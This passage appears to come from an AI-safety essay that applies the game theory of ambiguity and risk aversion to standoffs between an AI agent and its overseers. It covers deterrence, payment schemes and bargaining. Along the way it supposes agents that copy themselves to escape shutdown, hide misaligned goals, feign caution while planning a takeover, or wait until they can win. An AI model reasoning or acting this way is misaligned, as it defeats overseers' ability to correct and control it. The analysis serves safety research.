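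With strategic complements, a change in one side's attitude pushes both sides in the same direction. Eichberger and Kelsey prove this for the kind of game in their existence proof, as long as the others' actions affect each player only through some total. If one player becomes more pessimistic and the amount of perceived ambiguity stays fixed, every player's action in the highest and lowest equilibria either falls or stays the same, even for players whose attitudes have not changed.

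They also show that enough ambiguity leaves only one equilibrium. A player with little confidence in its expectations responds less when they change. In the mutual-fear game, the total weight a side gives to a strike is γ + (1 − γ − λ)π, where π is its expected probability of a strike. As π rises from 0 to 1, this weight rises from γ to 1 − λ. Peace and war can both be equilibria only if that range includes 1/10, and the range shrinks as γ + λ grows.

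Once expectations no longer matter, attitudes decide which equilibrium is left. The table assumes that both sides are alike.

| Share of the doubt that is pessimistic | Total doubt (γ + λ) above which one outcome remains | Remaining outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | Mutual strikes |
| 50% | 20% | Mutual strikes |
| 20% | 50% | Mutual strikes |
| 5% | 95% | Mutual restraint |

Two sides that respond to doubt mostly with optimism can still strike each other. With a 20 percent share of pessimism and a total doubt of 60 percent, γ is 0.12, which is over the limit. They strike because mistaken restraint is nine times as harmful as a mistaken strike. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, a majority of optimism would be enough to favour peace.

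### A model of peace-making

Eichberger and colleagues apply these ideas to a peace process. Two parties to a conflict each choose an effort s between 0 and 1. Each unit of effort costs the party that makes it c, for instance because extremists in its own camp threaten its leaders. Both parties get the same benefit:

- 1 if both make the full effort
- ε(s₁ + s₂)² otherwise, where ε is below 1/4.

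The benefit from partial effort stays below 1, to reflect that even a war of very low intensity differs in kind from peace. Because the benefit grows faster than the cost, a party always does best to make either no effort or full effort.

If c is below ε, full effort is the better choice whatever the other party does, and if c is above 1 − ε, no effort is always better. Ambiguity makes no difference in either case. Between these limits there are two equilibria in definite actions, one with full effort on both sides and one with no effort on either. Eichberger and colleagues think this middle case is the realistic one for conflicts such as those in Northern Ireland and the Middle East. They prove that enough optimism leaves only the peaceful, full-effort equilibrium and that enough pessimism leaves only the one without effort.

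The paper does not calculate the threshold, but it is easy to find for particular values. If ε is 0.1, a party that expects full effort from the other and has no optimism makes the effort itself as long as γ is at most (0.9 − c)/0.8. That limit is 75 percent when c is 0.3 and 12.5 percent when c is 0.8. A peace process with a low c can therefore withstand a great deal of fear, while one with a high c is almost as fragile as peace in the mutual-fear game.

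The two models describe different dangers, though. In the peace-making model, a party that makes the full effort alone wastes some of it, and its payoff is −0.2 when c is 0.3, but it does not give its opponent an opening for a decisive attack. Pessimism in this model makes the parties stop trying to end an existing conflict, whereas in the mutual-fear game it makes them start one. The peace-making model would suit a standoff in which the agent and its overseers were negotiating an agreement and the worst outcome for either was making concessions for nothing.

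The historical evidence for the model is thin. Eichberger and colleagues quote Garret FitzGerald, a former Irish prime minister, who saw ambiguity in every part of the Northern Ireland peace process, including the meaning of the ceasefire and the commitment to give up weapons. He believed that peace would not have come so close without it. Much of this ambiguity was vagueness in what the parties said. Vague statements can leave an opponent unsure of the odds, but they can also help leaders by letting each side tell its supporters a different story. The model leaves out this second effect.

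### The burglar and the false alarm

The fear in the mutual-fear game is much older than the theory of ambiguity. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes a householder who goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and so on without end. Schelling asked whether such reasoning could lead two rational players to shoot, with each round of suspicion adding to the last.

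In his first model, each side gets 1 from peace, 0.5 from attacking alone, 0 if both attack, and −0.5 if only the other side attacks. Each side has some probability of attacking when it should not, because it is irrational, makes a mistake or has different payoffs from the ones its opponent assumes. Both sides know both probabilities.

Schelling found that the two sides' suspicions do not build up. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake, trying to keep the peace is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so neither attacks on purpose. If one side's chance is 80 percent, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side, knowing this, attacks as well. With these payoffs, war can start only by mistake as long as both sides' chances are below 50 percent, but it is certain if either side's chance is above that.

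Schelling's general condition for restraint is the same as the one for γ, with the probability of a mistaken attack in place of the pessimism weight, and it gives the same limit of 10 percent in the mutual-fear game. In his model, mistaken attacks really happen, at the rate both sides expect, so a side can reduce the danger by making fewer mistakes. The pessimism weight, however, describes the player who is afraid, so an agent that never malfunctioned could still face overseers with a γ of 0.2. Making the agent more reliable would help only if it also made the overseers more confident.

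Schelling found ways that suspicion can reinforce itself. One is nervousness, where each person becomes more likely to shoot when they see the other's hand shake. Another depends on warning systems and can affect even calm, rational players. A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and a false alarm may lead the player who receives it to attack. When the danger from the opponent grows, a player usually does best to accept more false alarms. This puts the opponent in greater danger, so the opponent makes its own system more sensitive too.

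Overseers who rely on automatic monitoring could start a similar cycle. Suppose they set a monitor to shut the agent down at any sign that it is preparing for a takeover. An agent that feared a mistaken shutdown might make a backup copy of itself, which would look like preparation for a takeover. The overseers might respond by making the monitor more sensitive, which would give the agent more reason to fear a mistaken shutdown.

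In Schelling's model, two sides that are equally prone to unprovoked attack would both be better off if neither had a warning system. But if one side is much less prone to attack than the other, it may prefer that both have warning systems, though less sensitive ones than they would choose without an agreement. Overseers who trust themselves more than they trust the agent are closer to this second case. Either agreement would be hard to enforce, because a system's sensitivity depends on how long its operators would wait for confirmation in an emergency, and the other side cannot observe that in advance.

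Schelling also noticed that a player can gain by protecting its opponent. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy one for them, since they cannot do business otherwise. By the same reasoning, an agent that wanted peace could benefit from helping its overseers secure their systems against it.

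### Small private doubts

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) shows that fear can destroy peace even when neither side is ambiguity-averse and both are very well informed. In the model, two armed groups choose in every period between peace and attack. Peace lets them continue to the next period, and an attack starts a war. War can result from a predatory motive, which is what a group would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, or a preemptive motive, which is what it would save by attacking an opponent that was about to attack.

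If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, only the predatory motive matters, so peace is possible as long as neither group would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. Chassang and Padro i Miquel then suppose that each group has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace and cannot see the other's. In that case, when the groups are alike, peace survives only if lasting peace is worth more than a surprise attack by a margin larger than the preemptive motive.

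A simplified version of the mutual-fear game, played once, shows why. The value of peace is x instead of 4, and each side has a private, very accurate estimate of x.

1. A side whose estimate is below 3 strikes whatever it expects, because a lone strike is worth 3.
2. A side whose estimate is exactly 3 sees about an even chance that the other side's estimate is lower and that the other side will strike. Restraint is then worth at most ½ × 3 − ½ × 9 = −3, while striking is never worth less than 0, so it strikes.
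3. A side with a slightly higher estimate now has to fear everyone who strikes in the second step, so it strikes too.

The same reasoning applies at higher and higher values of x, until restraint and striking have equal expected payoffs for a side that thinks the other is as likely to strike as not. That happens when x/2 − 4.5 = 1.5, or x = 12. Peace is worth only 4, which is below this threshold, so both sides strike even if their estimates are almost perfect.

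Peace in the mutual-fear game can therefore survive a pessimism weight of 10 percent but not the smallest private doubt of this kind. However, the argument starts only if each side thinks it possible that peace is worth less than a lone strike, or at least that the other side thinks so, and so on. If both sides knew that peace was always worth more than 3, no one would strike in the first step and mutual restraint would remain an equilibrium. In a standoff with an AI agent, the overseers could hardly be certain of that.

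Private doubts also differ from ambiguity in that one side's security can make up for the other's fear. Chassang and Padro i Miquel's condition requires the two sides' thresholds, each given by m/(m + k), to add up to more than 1. If the overseers are very secure and have a threshold of 0.8, peace can survive private doubts even when the agent's threshold is only 0.3. Under ambiguity, an agent with a threshold of 0.3 and a γ of 0.4 will strike however secure the overseers are.

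Several of their conclusions about deterrence depend on the preemptive motive:

- Weapons always help to keep the peace in the model if both sides know exactly what peace is worth. With private doubts, very destructive weapons still help, because after a nuclear exchange it hardly matters who fired first. Less destructive ones, such as semi-automatic guns, can make war more likely if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than anyone else.
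- Unequal strength can help to prevent war when there are private doubts. The stronger side has little to fear, and the weaker side gains little by striking first. But the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make conquest unattractive.
- The promise of outside intervention can help even if the intervention would come late, because it makes a surprise attack less disastrous for the victim.

The point about inequality fits Goldstein's view that the interesting standoffs involve agents of intermediate power. Fear of a first strike should be greatest when either side could win by moving first.

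A court might intervene by ordering overseers to restore an agent they had shut down without good reason. If this raised the agent's payoff from being struck first from −9 to −4, its threshold would double to 20 percent. But a body that stopped conflicts early might also reduce the harm an attacker suffers in war. If the agent's payoff from a lone strike also rose from 3 to 3.5, the threshold would be only 11 percent.

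### What ambiguity adds to a pessimistic probability

An observer of the mutual-fear game could not tell whether a side is pessimistic or believes the opponent might strike. A side with a γ of 0.2 that expects restraint makes the same choice as an ambiguity-neutral side that thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a strike. This is because the opponent's strike is the worst case for both of the side's own actions, so pessimism always adds weight to a strike. If the opponent is certain to hold back, the ambiguity-neutral side's 20 percent estimate is wrong, and Nash equilibrium does not allow wrong beliefs. The pessimistic side can correctly expect restraint and still act as if there were a 20 percent chance of a strike.

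The choices can differ when the agent's actions have different worst cases. Suppose an agent discovers that its goals are not the ones its developers intended. Some overseers would work with an agent that admitted this but shut down one they caught hiding it. Others would shut down an agent that admitted it but never notice one that kept quiet. The agent does not know which kind it faces. The agent's payoffs below are illustrative.

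| | Overseers reward honesty | Overseers punish honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent discloses | 6 | 0 |
| Agent conceals | 0 | 6 |
| Agent strikes | 2 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the overseers reward honesty, disclosing is worth 6p and concealing is worth 6(1 − p). One of the two is always worth at least 3, so an ambiguity-neutral agent never strikes, whatever value it assigns to p. A maxmin agent that knows only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.8 values disclosing at 1.2, because p might be 0.2, and concealing at 1.2, because p might be 0.8. It therefore strikes, even though no single value of p would justify doing so.

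*A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2016) proves that, under smooth ambiguity preferences, greater ambiguity aversion expands the set of justifiable actions, meaning those that are a best reply to some belief. So even if an engineer checks every probability an agent might hold and finds none that makes a strike the best reply, an ambiguity-averse agent might still strike.

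A coin toss could help here, as it could for the agent choosing which site to attack. Using one to decide whether to disclose would be worth 3 to an agent that accepts such hedges. A more dependable remedy is for the overseers to make their policy on disclosure known and keep to it. The policy would not have to be perfectly predictable, because an agent that knew p was above one third would value disclosing at more than 2 and would not strike.

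Ambiguous information can have a similar effect. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2023) describes a large group of people who each decide whether to invest in a project. Investing pays 2 if the project succeeds and −1 if it fails, and not investing pays 0. Conditions are good with probability one half, and the project succeeds only if they are good and more than two thirds of the group invest. Each person gets a private signal about the conditions, which is right with probability p.

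If everyone knows that p is one half, the signals are worthless, and everyone investing is an equilibrium. If everyone knows that p is 1, everyone with a good signal investing is an equilibrium. But if p could be anything from one half to 1, and people go by the worst case, nobody invests. Someone with a bad signal assumes that it is accurate and stays out. Someone with a good signal assumes that the signals are worthless, and so expects half the group to have bad signals and stay out, and the project to fail. People treat bad signals as reliable and good ones as unreliable, which they would not do under any single value of p.

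Overseers might read a test of an agent's intentions in the same way. Suppose they think there is a 15 percent chance that the agent is about to strike, and their test's accuracy could be anything from 50 to 100 percent, whether or not the agent means to strike. In the worst case, an alarming result raises the probability of a strike to 100 percent and a reassuring one leaves it at 15 percent. Both figures are above the 10 percent limit in the mutual-fear game, so the overseers strike whatever the result. If they knew the test was at least 62 percent accurate, a reassuring result would bring the probability below 10 percent and they could hold back. Measuring the accuracy of such tests could therefore prevent a strike even if the tests did not improve.

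Ui finds that ambiguous information favours whichever action has a constant payoff. Speculators considering an attack on a currency can safely do nothing, so ambiguous news makes a currency crisis less likely. Creditors deciding whether to renew a loan can safely refuse, so such news makes a debt crisis more likely. Neither action in the mutual-fear game has a constant payoff, but striking never yields less than 0, while restraint can yield −9.

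## When ambiguity aversion leads to restraint

An agent that gives enough weight to the worst case strikes first in the mutual-fear game but holds back in the deterrence game, even if it expects the overseers to be unprepared. The overseers respond to their own doubts by tightening control.

### Solving the deterrence game

Take an agent that has a pessimism weight γ and no optimism, and that expects relaxed overseers. If it is right, a takeover attempt pays 10 and compliance pays 4. The worst case for either action is that the overseers turn out to be forceful, which makes an attempt worth −10 and compliance worth 2. The two actions therefore have the values

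compliance: 4(1 − γ) + 2γ = 4 − 2γ

attempt: 10(1 − γ) − 10γ = 10 − 20γ.

The agent complies if γ is at least 1/3. Overseers who expect compliance make a similar comparison:

relaxed: 5(1 − γ) − 20γ = 5 − 25γ

forceful: 3(1 − γ) + 0γ = 3 − 3γ.

Let γ_A be the agent's pessimism weight and γ_O the overseers'. The overseers stay relaxed only if γ_O is at most 1/11, or about 9 percent. Above that, they are forceful whatever they expect the agent to do, because expecting an attempt would only strengthen the case for force. There are three cases.

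| Pessimism weights | Outcome |
|---|---|
| γ_O ≤ 1/11 and γ_A ≥ 1/3 | Calm on both sides: the agent complies and the overseers are relaxed |
| γ_O > 1/11, any γ_A | The agent complies under forceful oversight |
| γ_O < 1/11 and γ_A < 1/3 | Mixed: each side is indifferent between its two actions |

When the overseers are fearful, the agent's own attitude doesn't matter. It understands that they will be forceful, so it expects a payoff of 2 from complying and −10 from an attempt.

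The calm outcome gives the agent a payoff of 4 and the overseers 5. Their expected payoffs in the Nash equilibrium are only 3.33 and 2.73, so the agent's doubt benefits both of them. Eichberger and Kelsey note that ambiguity can make players better off in this way, measured by the payoffs they actually receive. The overseers' fear helps them slightly if the agent has no doubts, just as a visibly forceful posture would, but it lowers their payoff by 2 if the agent is pessimistic enough to comply anyway.

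In the mixed case, let f be the probability with which the agent expects forceful overseers, and t the probability with which the overseers expect an attempt. Each side is indifferent when its pessimism weight and its discounted expectation add up to the Nash probability:

γ_A + (1 − γ_A)f = 1/3, so f = (1/3 − γ_A) / (1 − γ_A)

γ_O + (1 − γ_O)t = 1/11, so t = (1/11 − γ_O) / (1 − γ_O).

With γ_A = 0.2 and γ_O = 0.05, f is 1/6 and t is about 4.3 percent. Both of the agent's actions are then best replies, so this moderately pessimistic agent might comply or might attempt a takeover.

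### A firm that stays out of an open market

The payoffs of the deterrence game are illustrative, but Eichberger and colleagues analyse an economic example with much the same logic. A firm decides whether to enter a monopolist's market. If it stays out, it gets 0. If it enters, the monopolist can accommodate it, in which case both earn a profit d, or start a price war, in which case both lose L.

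The monopolist would lose money by fighting a rival that had already entered, so it will accommodate as long as it gives entry any weight. Under Nash equilibrium, the rival expects this and enters, however small its profit d and however large the loss L it would suffer in a price war. A pessimistic rival that puts weight γ on a price war values entry at (1 − γ)d − γL and stays out if γ is at least d/(d + L). If the profit would be 2 million dollars and the loss 3 million, a γ of 40 percent is enough to keep the rival out, even though the monopolist would accommodate it.

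Eichberger and colleagues think it plausible that profits and losses should affect the decision in this way. This is also plausible for a takeover, although in the Nash equilibrium a larger payoff from success does not make an attempt more likely. Under ambiguity, raising the payoff of a successful takeover from 10 to 20 raises the agent's threshold from 1/3 to 4/7. An agent with a γ of 0.4 would then move from calm compliance to the mixed case. Making failure worse lowers the threshold. If the agent lost 25 instead of 10 in a failed attempt, a γ of 0.18 would be enough to restrain it.

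This kind of restraint may wear off. Eichberger and colleagues suspect that a firm would grow more confident, and more likely to enter, as it saw the monopolist accommodate other entrants. An agent that watched its overseers stay relaxed for years could likewise lose the doubt that kept it compliant.

### Why the same attitude has opposite effects

Pessimism leads the agent to comply and the overseers to be forceful, because these actions let each side avoid its worst outcome. The agent's worst payoff, −10, comes from attempting a takeover against forceful overseers, and the overseers' worst, −20, comes from being relaxed during an attempt.

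Both results follow from one rule: ambiguity aversion favours the action with the better worst case. Suppose a side's bold action beats its safe one by D if its expectation is right, while the worst payoff of the safe action is better by W. The safe action's overall advantage is γW − (1 − γ)D, so a pessimist takes it once γ exceeds

D / (D + W).

| Side | Safe action | D | W | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
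| Either side in the mutual-fear game | Strike | 1 | 9 | 1/10 |
| Agent in the deterrence game | Comply | 6 | 12 | 1/3 |
| Overseers in the deterrence game | Be forceful | 2 | 20 | 1/11 |
| Firm considering entry | Stay out | d | L | d/(d + L) |

"Safe" here describes only the payoffs of the side that is choosing. In the mutual-fear game the safe action is to attack.

The same reversal occurs in markets. In one of Eichberger and colleagues' models, two firms choose how much to produce, and the worst case is that the rival floods the market. Pessimistic firms therefore produce less. If the price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs 0.2 to make, each firm produces 0.267 units when neither has doubts and 0.25 when both have a γ of 0.2. The price rises from 0.47 to 0.50, and both firms earn more, as if they had agreed to limit supply. In another model, the firms set prices, and the worst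 case is that the rival cuts its price to cost. Pessimistic firms therefore cut their own prices, which makes competition fiercer.

If the agent and the overseers are equally pessimistic, the deterrence game can never be calm, since no γ is both above 1/3 and below 1/11. Calm requires an agent at least 3.67 times as pessimistic as its overseers. In practice the overseers may well be more pessimistic than the agent, since they may understand it less well than it understands them. If doubt reflects ignorance, the overseers would have more doubt, and the most likely result is compliance under forceful oversight.

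With ordinary risk aversion, the agent's attitude can matter more than the overseers'. In *The effect of risk aversion on the outcomes of inspection games*, Deutsch and Golany compare games between an inspector and an agent. They find that the agent's risk aversion has the stronger effect, because both players' equilibrium strategies and utilities depend on it. In the deterrence game, by contrast, the overseers' attitude to ambiguity can settle the outcome alone, since the agent complies whenever the overseers' γ is above 1/11.

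### Keeping the agent guessing

If the agent's doubt restrains it, the overseers may want to preserve that doubt. Lang and Wambach (2008), in *The fog of fraud*, make this argument about insurance. Most insurers publish little about how often they detect fraud, even though announcing thorough audits might seem likely to deter it. Lang and Wambach show that uncertainty about detection can deter ambiguity-averse customers from making false claims. Committing to an audit policy would remove that uncertainty, so an insurer may do better not to commit to one or publish its detection rates.

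The advantage of secrecy in the deterrence game depends on how pessimistic the agent is. The table gives the overseers' payoff from three policies.

| Overseers' policy | Agent with no doubts | Agent with γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always forceful, and visibly so | 3 | 3 |
| Forceful on a random third of days, with the schedule's odds public | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Posture kept secret | 2.73 | 5 |

The public schedule works because an agent that knows the odds is just willing to comply, though strictly speaking the overseers would have to be forceful slightly more than a third of the time. Secrecy works better than the public schedule only against an agent whose γ is at least 1/3. Against an agent without doubts, secrecy is the worst of the three policies.

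Calford and DeAngelo (2020), in *Ambiguity & Enforcement*, reach a similar conclusion about policing. An agency that wants to minimise crime should conceal how it has allocated its resources if offenders are averse to uncertainty, and reveal the allocation if they are attracted to it. An agency that wants to catch as many offenders as possible should do the reverse. Overseers have both aims at different times, since they want to prevent an attempt on a real system but would rather see a misaligned agent make one in a sealed test.

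Secrecy is also dangerous if the overseers have misjudged which game they are in, because an agent with the payoffs of the mutual-fear game would respond to the same doubt by striking.

### When compliance is no safer than rebellion

The agent's restraint depends on one number, the payoff of 2 that it gets from complying under forceful overseers. Suppose that forceful overseers shut down even a compliant agent, so that this payoff is −10, the same as for a failed takeover. If the agent expects forceful overseers with probability f, an attempt is then better than compliance by

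6(1 − γ)(1 − f).

This is positive for every γ below 1 unless the agent is certain that the overseers will be forceful, in which case the agent is indifferent. Pessimism therefore never makes the agent comply. Both actions have the same worst case, so pessimism makes the agent care less about the choice but doesn't change which action is better.

Less drastic treatment of compliant agents also weakens restraint.

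| Compliant agent's payoff under forceful overseers | γ needed for compliance when the agent expects relaxed ones |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| −4 | 50% |
| −8 | 75% |
| −10 | 100% |

A forceful posture can therefore deter an agent only if compliant agents fare noticeably better under it than rebellious ones. Close monitoring and limits on access can meet this condition. Deleting any agent that arouses suspicion may not, because an innocent agent could lose as much as a guilty one. If a compliant agent's payoff fell below −10, for example because the overseers retrained compliant agents to oppose their former goals, a takeover attempt would become the agent's safe action, and a more pessimistic agent would be more inclined to attempt it.

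### How optimism undoes restraint

In the deterrence game an attempt succeeds if the overseers are relaxed and fails if they are forceful, so an agent that is optimistic about their posture is optimistic about its own success. Let λ be the agent's optimism weight. The total weight it gives to a forceful posture is

γ + (1 − γ − λ)f,

and it complies when this is at least 1/3.

Optimism can weaken restraint by replacing pessimism. If an agent's total doubt, γ + λ, is 0.5 and all of it is pessimistic, the agent complies even when it expects relaxed overseers. If only 60 percent of the doubt is pessimistic, γ is 0.3 and the agent prefers an attempt. With this much total doubt, the agent complies only if at least two thirds of the doubt is pessimistic.

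Optimism also makes an agent harder to deter. An agent with no pessimism and a λ of 0.5 must expect forceful overseers with probability 2/3 before it complies, twice the probability required for an agent with no doubts. If λ is above 2/3, the agent makes an attempt even when it expects forceful overseers, because it gives too much weight to the chance that they won't be forceful. Unless the overseers are also extreme optimists, they will be forceful and the attempt will fail. The agent then gets −10 and the overseers get 0, which is worse for both than if the agent had complied with forceful overseers.

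Such optimism is common among people who take on risky projects. Eichberger and colleagues cite interviews in which new entrepreneurs' estimates of their chances of success bore no relation to their education, experience or starting capital. They also cite a finding that optimistic life insurance agents sold more policies in their first year and were less likely to quit. If optimism helps an AI agent persist at hard tasks, training that rewards results might strengthen that optimism.

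The overseers could not rely on an agent's own account of its attitude to ambiguity. If they believe that its γ is above 1/3, and their own doubts are small, they will relax. An optimistic agent planning a takeover would want this, so it would gain by appearing cautious.

### Paying an agent to cooperate

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes that developers pay AI agents for their work and let them spend the money largely as they like, subject to safety checks. This is meant to give a misaligned agent something to lose if it rebels.

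Payment alone could be impossibly expensive. An agent that wanted as many resources as possible, and that put its chance of taking over the universe at 50 percent, would accept nothing less than half the universe. Forethought therefore recommends training agents to be risk-averse about resources. Its preferred target is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, which has the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

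where w is the agent's wealth, including the present value of its future payments, and α measures its risk aversion. If w is in dollars and α is 0.01, then 100 dollars has a utility of 0.63, 394 dollars has 0.98, and no sum, however large, reaches 1.

Suppose a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and leaves the agent with nothing if it fails. The expected utility of rebelling is then at most 0.5. If the agent believes there is a 51 percent chance that people will honour an offer of x dollars, the expected utility of cooperating is 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 when x is above 100 × ln 51, so an offer of about 394 dollars is enough. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

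More generally, if the agent expects payment with probability p and a successful rebellion with probability s, the offer must exceed

(1/α) · ln(p / (p − s)).

With p at 90 percent and s at 50 percent, 82 dollars would be enough. But if p is no higher than s, no offer is large enough, because even unlimited wealth has a utility of only 1.

Forethought concedes that it looks unwise to prefer a 51 percent chance of 394 dollars to a 50 percent chance of the universe. But it argues that an agent with these preferences would have no obvious reason to abandon them, because nobody could exploit them through a series of trades that left the agent worse off for certain. CARA agents also don't become more willing to gamble as they grow richer, which matters if they are to accumulate wages.

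The exact degree of risk aversion does not matter much. An agent with an α 10,000 times smaller would require 3.94 million dollars, or about 1,000 dollars a day, which might still be less than its work was worth. But an agent can also be too risk averse. With an α of 0.1, it would rather steal 10 dollars with a 99 percent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of a payment, however large.

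Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can reinforce each other. Suppose that payment and risk aversion together reduced how much better a successful takeover is than compliance in the deterrence game, from 6 to 0.5. The agent's threshold would fall from 33 to 4 percent, so even slight pessimism would keep it compliant.

### When the promise is ambiguous too

Forethought's calculation uses definite probabilities that the agent will be paid and that a rebellion will succeed. In a standoff, both depend on what the overseers do, and the agent may be unsure about both. If the same pessimism weight γ applied to each, the necessary offer would still be about 394 dollars. A broken promise and a failed rebellion both leave the agent with nothing, so γ would reduce the value of each option by the same proportion.

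However, a small difference in γ can change the outcome. If the agent had a γ of only 2 percent about payment and none about rebellion, cooperating would be worth at most 0.98 × 0.51 = 0.4998, which is less than 0.5, so no offer would succeed.

The agent's doubts about payment and success may also have a common source. Suppose the overseers could be disciplined or careless. Disciplined overseers guard their systems well and keep their promises, while careless ones do neither. The developers can handle payments themselves or leave them to independent trustees, who depend less on the overseers' conduct.

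| | Disciplined overseers | Careless overseers | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellion succeeds | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Developers pay | 92% | 10% | 51% | 10% |
| Trustees pay | 72% | 30% | 51% | 30% |

An ambiguity-neutral agent that thinks the two kinds of overseers are equally likely has Forethought's probabilities, 50 and 51 percent, and would accept about 394 dollars whether the developers or the trustees handle payment. A maxmin agent with no idea which kind it faces judges a rebellion as if the overseers were disciplined and a promise as if they were careless. If the developers handle payment, it compares a 20 percent chance of success with a 10 percent chance of payment and rebels, whatever the offer. If the trustees handle payment, it compares 20 percent with 30 percent and accepts 110 dollars.

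An ambiguity-averse agent can accept a smaller payment than a neutral one because it is unsure how strong the overseers' defences are, or refuse any payment because it is unsure they will keep their promises. Overseers should therefore make payment as predictable as possible, even if this somewhat lowers the average chance of payment, and keep their security arrangements secret. These aims may conflict, since an agent that knows its overseers hide things from it may also doubt their promises.

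Forethought discusses several ways to make offers credible. The most important is to pay agents consistently, in training and afterwards, which is easy when the sums are small. Companies could also adopt honesty policies, set aside a communication channel in which nobody ever makes a false offer, or establish a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet agents' reasonable requests. But developers control almost everything an agent sees, so it has reason to distrust evidence that an offer is real. Developers and users may also make fake offers, for example in tests, which would make real ones less credible.

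Credibility also protects the overseers against rival bidders. In Forethought's example, the agent would prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to an outsider's offer of the whole universe if it put only 50 percent trust in the outsider's promise. A maxmin agent would judge each offer by the lowest probability it considered possible that the promise would be kept, so an outsider with an unknown record would be at a greater disadvantage.

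Training may not produce the required attitude to ambiguity. One of Forethought's methods offers the agent choices between lotteries with stated odds and rewards the choices that a CARA agent would make. Forethought warns that an agent trained this way might be risk-averse at a roulette table, where the odds are clear, but not when considering a rebellion whose odds are unclear.

Trainers could instead pay the agent during its ordinary training, setting each payment so that the utility it adds is proportional to the reward. For example, to add 0.1 to the utility of an agent with an α of 0.01 for each success, they would pay it $10.54 for the first and $11.78 for the second, because an extra dollar is worth less to it the second time. Maximising expected reward then also maximises expected utility, and the trainers need not know what odds the agent has in mind. This could make an agent risk-averse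 when the odds are unclear. But the method rewards results under the true odds of each training environment and gives no extra weight to the worst case, so it would not make an agent ambiguity-averse. If it worked perfectly, it would probably make the agent ambiguity-neutral.

### A cautious agent's reasons to rebel

A risk-averse agent might want control so that it can prevent a catastrophe it fears. Forethought gives the example of the mass production of something the agent hates. If such a catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of happening, a rebellion with a 50 percent chance of success would reduce that to 10 percent. Cooperating would leave it at 20 percent, but the agent could use its payment to offset some of the harm.

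With a 51 percent chance of payment, the chance of a catastrophe that the agent cannot offset is 9.8 percent if it cooperates and 10 percent if it rebels. A CARA agent cares so much about the worst outcomes that it prefers to cooperate, as long as the payment would offset a meaningful part of the harm.

A pessimism weight would not change this choice, because the worst outcome of cooperating, a catastrophe without payment, is as bad as a catastrophe after a failed rebellion. The weight would matter if the agent believed that overseers might do something worse to a cooperative agent than to a defeated rebel. That seems unlikely for most goals, but an agent that dreaded retraining more than deletion could believe it.

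### Agents that are likely to win

All of these forms of restraint weaken as an agent becomes more powerful. If a takeover attempt were worth 8 to the agent even against forceful overseers, it would be better than compliance whatever the overseers did, and no amount of pessimism would restrain the agent. Payment fails to restrain an agent that considers success at least as likely as payment. An agent with an α of 0.01 that was certain of receiving 800 dollars would hold back until its chance of success exceeded 99.97 percent, but a sufficiently powerful agent might have such a chance.

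Forethought accepts that payment might not restrain extremely powerful agents, but argues that less powerful ones will probably come first, perhaps including the same agents earlier in training. Such an agent would know that its training might fail, that an apparent opportunity might be a test and that monitors might be watching. It could think a rebellion would probably succeed and still think it more likely that it would be paid. People could pay it to reveal its goals, find security flaws and help align its more powerful successors.

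Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses a different argument to reach a similar condition. Some agents may have unintended desires that are easy to satisfy, such as wanting high scores from whatever program grades their work. Developers could give such an agent 99 percent of what it wants in this respect, as long as they did not catch it undermining their control. The agent would then have no reason to attempt a takeover unless its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would honor the deal.

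Redwood Research lists three ways in which the strategy of satisfying an agent's modest desires could fail: the agent may be very confident of success, it may not believe the developers, or it may also have ambitions that would take many resources to satisfy. In the last case, those ambitions could determine its behaviour once the modest desires are satisfied, although the agent would still have something to lose if the developers caught it.

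Forethought's answer depends on people acting before agents become too powerful. An agent that expected to become much stronger might turn down a modest payment for revealing its goals, and wait instead. From the outside, its waiting would look the same as the restraint of an agent that had accepted the bargain.

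## Bargaining when the odds of victory are ambiguous

An agent that accepts payment instead of rebelling has struck a bargain with its overseers. The two example games leave out this option of dividing what the sides would otherwise fight over. Fighting uses up part of the prize, so some division should suit both sides better than a fight. Political scientists have long asked why wars happen anyway, and ambiguity about who would win changes some of their answers.

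### Why fighting is a puzzle

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two people who can keep 100 dollars if they agree how to split it. If they don't, each can pay 20 dollars to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 30 dollars to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 30.

The same reasoning applies to an agent and its overseers. Let the prize be worth 1, let p be the agent's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_O be the two sides' costs of fighting. War is worth p − c_A to the agent and 1 − p − c_O to the overseers. If x is the agent's share in a settlement, both sides prefer the settlement when

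p − c_A < x < p + c_O.

This range is c_A + c_O wide, so some settlement exists as long as fighting costs something. The result requires that neither side likes risk for its own sake, that the prize is divisible, and that both sides know there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates differ. Fearon thinks most disputes are divisible in principle, since the sides can add payments or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

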